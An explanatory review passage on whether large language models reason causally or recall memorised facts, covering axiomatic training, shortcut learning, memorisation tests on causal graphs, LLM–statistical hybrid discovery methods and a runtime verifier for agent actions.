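The October 2025 version of the paper also applies the method to a pretrained LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. After the model was trained on d-separation, its accuracy on the d-separation questions in the CLEAR benchmark rose from 60% to 70% for yes-or-no questions (the paper's introduction gives the starting point as 30%) and from 33% to 50% for multiple choice. GPT-4 scored 63% on the yes-or-no questions and 37% on multiple choice. If these percentages are fractions of 30, as they appear to be, a ten-point gain is three questions.

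Corr2Cause, the other benchmark, tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations among a few variables. Training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, ahead of GPT-4's 0.29, but 72% of the claims the trained model accepted were still false. Training on d-separation raised the score only to 0.20, even though the task starts from the kind of facts that d-separation is about.

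### A rule or a shortcut?

Because the names are random, the small network can't have been repeating memorized causal facts. This is evidence against the causal parrots conjecture as a general claim about such networks, though it is less clear what the network learned instead.

On forward chains, following the arrows gives the same answers as saying yes whenever the first name in the question appears earlier in the text than the second. Vashishtha and colleagues trained one network on forward chains only, and it got 87% on forward chains of 15 variables, better than the network in the table. On reversed chains of six variables it got 13%. Guessing would have got about 50%, so the network was almost certainly relying on the order of mention. A comparable network that had seen flipped arrows in training got 91%. Success on longer graphs is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, because a shortcut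 can work on them too.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found the same problem in the related task of deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph. Their two-layer transformers (the network design behind LLMs) were nearly perfect on new random graphs of the kind used in training, but almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two separate chains. The models had learned to guess from how many neighbours each point had.

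The team proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can follow paths of up to 3^L steps, and that training on too many graphs with longer paths teaches it the shortcut. Restricting training to graphs within the limit taught it the correct method. The 12-layer network that Sharma's team trained would have a limit of more than half a million steps. The proof doesn't strictly cover a network that reads sentences, but it suggests that having too few layers isn't why accuracy falls on chains of 15.

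The shape of the graph also matters. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that transformers learned connections well in grid-like graphs, where comparing two points' coordinates shows whether they are connected, but struggled with graphs made of many separate chains. Their transformers had to learn the graph during training instead of reading it in the prompt, so the results are only loosely comparable.

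The small network seems to have learned a procedure that works on graphs somewhat unlike its training data, but less well as the graphs grow. That is more than recall but well short of mastering the rule. Transitivity also isn't specific to causation, since the same training would work with "is taller than" in place of "causes". d-separation is a better test of causal reasoning, and the small network's results on it are more fragile.

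Vashishtha and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4's ability comes from noisy demonstrations of such rules in web text. This is plausible and would explain how a model could learn to reason from passive data, but they did not test it.

### Asking an imperfect expert for less

Sharma has also worked on asking LLMs questions that they are less likely to get wrong. He is again the last author of *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. The paper treats both LLMs and people as "imperfect experts". It recommends asking for the order in which variables can affect each other, and using other methods to determine the exact arrows in the causal graph.

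A question about two variables can't separate a direct cause from one that acts through a third, as with smoking, tar and cancer. Even a perfect expert's answers therefore produce surplus arrows if a program draws one for every yes, and the error grows quickly with the graph. In a chain of five variables, a perfect expert says yes to all ten pairs, but only four of them are arrows. Precision is 0.4 and recall is 1, so

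F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57

All ten answers are nevertheless right about the order.

To estimate the effect of X on Y, analysts have to compare cases that are alike in any common causes of the two. A correct order is enough for this if no common cause is missing from the list, because analysts can then compare cases that are alike in everything that comes before X. Fisher's genotype was a common cause that nobody had measured, so no ordering of the measured variables would have accounted for it.

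Real LLMs also give contradictory answers. If a model's answers are that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, the variables have no consistent order. The paper's solution is to ask about three variables at a time, forbid such loops within each group, and settle each pair by majority vote across all the groups that contain it, with GPT-4 breaking ties.

On a 20-variable network called Child, GPT-3.5's answers produced more than 3,000 loops when it was asked about pairs of variables and none when it was asked about groups of three. The order from the groups of three put only one true arrow backwards. Phi-3, a much smaller model, also produced no loops on Child with groups of three, while GPT-4 produced more than 10,000 with pairs. However, Phi-3's order put 17 arrows backwards, and GPT-4 helped break ties. Fifteen human annotators with no training in causality also did better with groups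 of three, producing no loops, whereas their answers about pairs produced loops on two of four graphs.

On the neuropathic pain data, GPT-3.5's order had only three arrows backwards, but it left out 13 of the 22 variables, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

The team then built *hybrid methods*, which combine an LLM's causal knowledge with statistical tests on data. With 250 samples of the pain data, one standard algorithm drew an average of 10.4 arrows backwards by itself and 5 when given the LLM's order. The paper describes the gains in estimating effects as unanimous, but in its own results for a small cancer network, adding the order to another algorithm raised the error from 0.20 to 0.30. The paper also says that LLMs probably can't help with completely new variables, as Kıcıman had conceded in 2023.

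### Working out an answer nobody has written down

Sharma's later papers test reasoning more directly. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, a model has to work out something hidden before it can answer. For example, if four trays of food at $10 each, plus an unknown fee per tray, came to $48, what would six trays have cost? The model has to infer the fee ($2), change the number of trays and recalculate the total ($72). If the question states the fee, the model can skip the first step, and the problem becomes an ordinary intervention.

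The team built such problems from short computer programs and school mathematics. Strong models of the time, including o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, lost 25 to 40% in accuracy when they had to infer the hidden value. Many earlier "counterfactual" tests left this step out, so they probably overstated LLMs' ability to reason about counterfactuals.

When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, its score on familiar kinds of program rose from 14% to 59%, but its score on programs with an unfamiliar kind of loop fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, scored higher on both, at 68% and 8.1%. Axiomatic training also teaches from ready-made answers, so its gains may not carry over to new kinds of problem as well as the benchmark scores suggest.

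Sharma also co-wrote *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which has a model answer a question, change a premise and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should agree. On school mathematics, most of the small open models in the study were right more often than they were consistent, and the authors suspect the models had memorised shortcuts. But consistency is an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a model can repeat a wrong answer or copy its first answer instead of working out the third.

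Benchmarks from 2026 come closer to what a scientist does. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, gave models data from published studies and had them choose a method and variables and estimate the effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 65 out of 100 on choosing the method and GPT-5-mini scored 54, though both are old models by now. o3 picked the right outcome variable 95% of the time, but it picked the right control variables, the ones to hold fixed, only 52% of the time. This result is more telling than the method scores because a causal order is supposed to guide the choice of control variables.

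*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on a task that makes prior knowledge nearly useless. The model has 15 experiments to find out why a simulated greenhouse, hospital ward or data centre is underperforming and recommend a fix, with about 25 controls to choose from. The names are realistic, but the program assigns each control's causal role at random. To pass, a model must recover at least 90% of the best available improvement and give a mostly correct causal explanation.

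GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. But when given a specific causal question and allowed to gather data to answer it, Opus 5.5 scored 98% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. For these two models, at least, the difficulty Sharma described in 2024 has narrowed. They can answer a well-posed causal question about an unfamiliar system but are much worse at deciding what to test.

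The GPT-6 models usually found the right control and moved it in the right direction, but then moved it by the wrong amount or missed a second control that the fix also needed. When a problem had two independent causes, no model fixed more than 6% of the systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by correlation and then tested them fixed nearly as many systems overall as GPT-6 Astra, but explained the causes poorly. Limited memory also contributed to the models' failures. They normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, and when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

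## 2025 and 2026: testing for memorisation, adding data and checking the output

By 2025 several groups had reported that LLMs given only the names of variables draw better causal graphs than statistical methods draw from measurements. Sharma's 2023 results had encouraged this work. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, October 2025), with Sharma as last author, argued that many such results come from benchmarks the models had probably seen in training.

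The paper cites his 2023 work with Kıcıman, along with an early paper by the Darmstadt group, among the studies that prompted interest in LLMs. It also warns that a model may seem to reason about causes while reproducing what it memorised, citing *Causal Parrots*. Two years after that critique, Sharma was raising its main concern himself, though only as a possibility. The criticism also applies to his own later work. An appendix lists the first version of *Causal Order* among the methods in this field, almost all of which had been tested on popular public graphs, and calls that kind of evaluation unreliable.

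### Rebuilding a graph from its name

The public graphs come from BNLearn, a collection that researchers have used for decades to test causal discovery. Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's training data for them, and a model doesn't memorise everything it was trained on. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could rebuild the graphs from fragments. In one test, the model got the name of a dataset and some of its variables, and had to list the rest. In another, it got the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and had to supply the missing arrows. In a third, it got a piece of the graph and had to supply everything else. The team varied the size of the fragment from nothing to three quarters.

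GPT-4 rebuilt the Asia, Cancer and Earthquake graphs perfectly (an F1 score of 1.00) when given each graph's name and variables but no arrows. On larger graphs it scored between 0.36 and 0.49.

A perfect score on that test is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. In the Cancer graph, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which causes breathlessness and a positive X-ray. A model that knows some medicine could work this out from the variable names without having memorised the graph. Apart from the dataset's name in the prompt, the test is the same as the usual LLM-based causal discovery task.

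Asking a model to list a dataset's variables is a better test, because medical knowledge doesn't reveal which five variables somebody chose for a teaching example. GPT-4 listed the Cancer variables perfectly from the dataset's name alone. It did the same for Child, the 20-variable network from *Causal Order*. Unexpectedly, when the team gave it a quarter of Child's variables as a hint, its score on the rest fell to 0.11, so these tests are noisy. GPT-4 also did better on Earthquake, the burglar-alarm example, when the prompt included the dataset's name. It drew every arrow, whereas in the test by Zečević and colleagues it could not say what would make the two people phone. The prompts differed in other ways, but the name probably helped it recall the example.

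None of this covers the Tübingen pairs, so it doesn't settle how much of Sharma's 97% was recall.

### Four graphs too new to copy

To get graphs that a model could not have copied, the team looked for scientific papers published after its training data ended. They used a version of GPT-4 with a cutoff in 2021 and found four graphs that experts had drawn since then:

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Where it comes from |
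|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | Five experts; an arrow stayed if at least two of them drew it |
| COVID-19 respiratory | 11 | 20 | Workshops with 7 to 12 medical experts, released in February 2022 |
| Sweden transport | 11 | 10 | A study of bus delays that lists required and forbidden arrows |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | The same project as the respiratory graph, extended to other organs |

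The dates rule out word-for-word copying of a whole graph, but a model could still know the individual facts, and the team did not want to prevent that. When a scientist asks an LLM about a new study, some of the relationships are likewise in textbooks, while nobody has written about others.

On the test that had produced three perfect scores, GPT-4 scored 0.00 on all four new graphs. Random guessing would be expected to score higher. The Alzheimer's graph has 19 of the 110 arrows possible between its eleven variables, so 19 arrows drawn at random would include about three correct ones, for an F1 of 0.17. When the team asked GPT-4 about the same variables with a different method, it scored 0.56. It could therefore get a fair amount right about Alzheimer's disease, and the zero may reflect a refusal or an answer in an unusable form. Srivastava and colleagues say that the low scores do not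 conclusively rule out memorisation. A few of the other scores were high. Given half of the COVID-19 respiratory graph, for example, GPT-4 named the remaining variables with an F1 of 0.91.

The method that scored 0.56 is a breadth-first search. It asks the model which variables have no causes on the list, then what each of those affects, and so on outwards until the graph is complete. On Asia the same search had scored 0.93. (The paper's introduction gives 0.54 for Alzheimer's and its table of results 0.56.)

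Memorisation probably explains some of that drop, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. It has more than twice as many arrows as the Asia graph, and the five experts disagreed substantially about what belonged in it. The team repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which came out after the new graphs and could have been trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were about the same. The team attributes this to the graphs being so rare online that the models had not memorised them.

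The result most relevant to Sharma's earlier work is for asking about every pair of variables, a method the paper credits to the 2023 study. The method scored 0.30 on the COVID-19 respiratory graph, 0.29 on Sweden transport and 0.22 on Alzheimer's. Its precision on Alzheimer's was 0.17, the same as for arrows drawn at random. In 2023, pairwise questions had produced an F1 of 0.7 on the neuropathic pain graph, which had been public since 2019. The Alzheimer's and neuropathic pain graphs differ in many ways, but after these results it would be unwise to expect 0.7 on a new graph.

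### What recalled facts are good for

Srivastava and colleagues argue that an LLM is worth using even if it is partly reciting and gets only about half of an unfamiliar graph right, because most scientific studies mix known variables with new ones. An LLM that is "purely memorizing scientific facts" can still supply the arrows among the known variables and so save a scientist time. Any ability to infer relationships more generally would be a bonus.

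This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the parrot charge makes LLMs useless for causal work. It doesn't refute the charge, since it holds even if the critics are entirely right. It is also more modest than the conclusion people drew from the 2023 scores, and closer to what Kıcıman said at the time about phenomena nobody has studied.

The scores are consistent with GPT-4 drawing on what has already been written about a subject. Its search did best on the respiratory effects of COVID-19, on which there was already a vast literature by 2021, getting nine of its ten arrows right. It did much worse on bus delays, where the variables have names like "preceding section travel time" and few people have written about how they affect each other. Only four of the 16 arrows it drew there were right, although the experts may have taken no position on some of the other twelve. These counts follow from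 the reported precision and recall.

But facts about pairs don't show which causes are direct, and data can help with that.

### Giving the LLM's graph to a statistical algorithm

The team built a simple hybrid method on the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. On its own, PC starts with a link between every two variables. It deletes the link between two variables if they turn out to be independent once some set of other variables is held fixed, because this means nothing connects them directly. Finally, it works out the directions of as many of the remaining links as it can.

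For data from the chain smoking → tar → cancer, PC would find that smoking and cancer are independent once tar is known, and would delete the link between smoking and cancer. It would keep the links from tar to the other two variables but could not determine their direction, because the reversed chain, or a graph in which tar causes both smoking and cancer, would produce the same independence.

The hybrid changes this procedure as follows:

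1. The LLM draws a graph by breadth-first search, without seeing the data.
2. PC deletes links as usual, except that it may not delete any link that is in the LLM's graph, whatever the data show.
3. The remaining links take their directions from the LLM's graph where it has them.
4. PC works out the other directions by its normal rules.

Suppose the LLM supplies just one arrow from memory, smoking → tar. PC can then work out the direction of the link between tar and cancer. If cancer also pointed at tar, smoking and cancer would be independent until tar was held fixed, as the burglar and the earthquake were before the alarm rang. The data don't show that pattern, so the arrow must run from tar to cancer.

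If the LLM also draws smoking → cancer, a surplus arrow of the kind *Causal Order* warned about, the hybrid keeps it and cannot remove it later. PC alone would delete the link.

The team tested the methods on data in which the variables affect each other in non-linear ways. The F1 scores were:

| Method | COVID-19 respiratory | Alzheimer's | Sweden transport | COVID-19 complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
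| LLM search alone | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC alone, linear test | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Best purely statistical method | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid, linear test | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid, non-linear test | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The COVID-19 respiratory result is the strongest evidence for the hybrid. PC alone found one of the 20 correct arrows and the LLM alone found nine, while the hybrid found 16. However, the hybrid also drew nine wrong arrows, compared with one for the LLM alone.

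On Sweden transport, the hybrid scored 0.67 against the LLM's 0.31, but most of that improvement comes from using data at all. PC alone got six of the ten arrows right, and the hybrid got seven. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the method. The hybrid is supposed to keep the LLM's links, yet the LLM drew 16 arrows and the hybrid ended up with 11. That could happen if the LLM had drawn several links in both directions, but the paper doesn't explain it.

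Every method failed on the graph with 63 variables. The better hybrid found about ten of the 138 arrows and drew well over a hundred wrong ones. The paper says the hybrids retain "an edge" here, which overstates the difference between 0.07 and 0.05.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that on every graph, at least one version of the hybrid had the highest score. But the best version varied between graphs, and a scientist who doesn't yet have the true graph can't tell which one to trust. On Sweden transport, the non-linear version did worse than PC with the linear test. The hybrid's advantage was also smaller on data with linear relationships. There, the better version scored 0.61 on the COVID-19 respiratory graph, against 0.60 for the LLM alone, and only matched the best version of PC on Sweden transport.

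The team generated all of these data synthetically from the experts' graphs, computing each variable from its causes plus random noise. This made the graphs correct by construction and ruled out unmeasured common causes, so Fisher's problem with the smoking data could not arise. Real measurements would be harder for the statistical half of the method to handle. The LLM also had to be an old one, trained before 2022, to guarantee that the graphs weren't in its training data. Current models contain much more knowledge, but testing them fairly requires newer graphs, so the team recommends making new ones from each year's papers.

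The team then tried to remove bad arrows from the hybrid's graph by running an independence test on each one and dropping a share of them according to the results. Dropping a quarter cut the COVID-19 respiratory score from 0.71 to 0.52, and the team concluded that it was better to leave the graph alone. That conclusion may be premature because, according to the paper, they sorted the arrows by ascending p-value and removed those at the top. A low p-value in an independence test is evidence that a link is real, so this procedure would remove the best-supported arrows first. If that description is accurate, the experiment provides little evidence about whether data could be used to remove an LLM's mistakes.

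### Checking the steps

In April 2026 Sharma co-organised a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The overview in the centre's *Causality and Large Language Models* still raises the question of whether LLMs' abilities amount to causal reasoning or are "simply a result of dataset memorization". The topics included the "verification of causal statements from LLMs". The *Participants* page lists Kıcıman, Lampinen and Dhami, who co-wrote *Causal Parrots*.

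Verification had become a large part of Sharma's work by then, mostly outside causal inference. A verifier is a separate check, often a program, that tests whether a model's step or answer obeys stated rules. Microsoft Research's *Agentic Verifiers* (2025) describes a project that covers commonsense, medical and legal reasoning and includes Sharma among its researchers. The project's main product so far is the system described in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), built for LLMs that reason at length or act as agents, for example by changing a customer's booking. Sharma is again the last author.

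In *Introducing Interwhen*, a talk from May 2026, Sharma explained that checking the final output isn't enough because agents can do things that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or moving a robot. He said that a second LLM is an unreliable judge, and that formal verifiers are reliable but had been restricted to mathematics and code. His example of an ordinary business rule was that a refund must go to the original payment method.

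Before the agent starts work, a strong LLM reads the company's policy and writes a small program to check each rule. A person can review these programs. While the agent is working, the system regularly copies it and asks the copy for the facts that the programs need, such as how the customer paid and where the refund is going. For simple actions, the system reads these facts directly from the agent's command. If a check fails, the system discards what the agent has written since that point, tells it what was wrong and lets it continue. After five failed corrections, the system returns "No solution". Checks normally run in the background, but an action that would change a record has to wait for approval.

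On 114 customer-service tasks for a telecom company, this raised the score of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 32% to 88%, and the model produced slightly less text than it had without checks. Programs written from the company's policy alone raised the score only to 42%. The rest of the gain came from rules that the team added after studying some of the model's failures, and from a check that the agent had taken every action the task required. In one case, the policy allowed adding at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A rule requiring exactly 2 GB partly teaches the model how to meet the benchmark's requirements. But companies also have unwritten rules, and somebody would have to find those in much the same way.

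The other weak point is the step that extracts facts from the agent's reasoning, because a correct program will reach the wrong verdict if it gets the wrong inputs. Bhat and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which a chain of reasoning is, at each step, either in order or faulty. Without verifiers, it goes wrong with probability δ and recovers with probability γ, so in the long run the share of the time it is in order is

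γ / (γ + δ)

If the chances of recovering and of going wrong are both 0.1, the share is one half. A verifier that catches 80% of faults and repairs half of those it catches raises the chance of recovery to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If it never raises a false alarm, the share becomes 0.42 / 0.52 ≈ 0.81. Missed faults only make the verifier less useful, but false alarms can make it harmful. If it also flags half of all correct steps as wrong, and this leads the model into an error in 80% of those cases, the chance of going wrong rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. The share then falls to 0.42 / 0.87 ≈ 0.48, so the model would do better without the verifier. In the team's tests, incomplete rules were a bigger problem than extraction errors, which occurred at 0.04% of the positions in a maze task and in none of about 14,600 agent actions.

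None of the eight benchmarks in the paper contains causal questions. Sharma draws the link to causal reasoning himself. On a copy of his homepage, apparently from early 2025, he calls axiomatic training "a framework for building reasoning verifiers" that can correct a model's output as it is produced. He adds that a model with 8 billion parameters was nearly twice as accurate as leading LLMs on causal tasks. The results he and his co-authors published that October show smaller leads over GPT-4, and they come from a model that answers the questions itself rather than checking another model's answers.

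Still, the idea is sensible for the part of causal reasoning that follows rules. A short program can use d-separation to check a conclusion that a model draws from a given graph. It could also catch a loop in a graph or a badly chosen set of control variables, a mistake o3 often made on CauSciBench. It can't confirm that smoking produces tar. The refund rule holds because the company wrote it, but an arrow in a causal graph needs evidence from the world. The October 2025 hybrid did not allow data to override the LLM's output.
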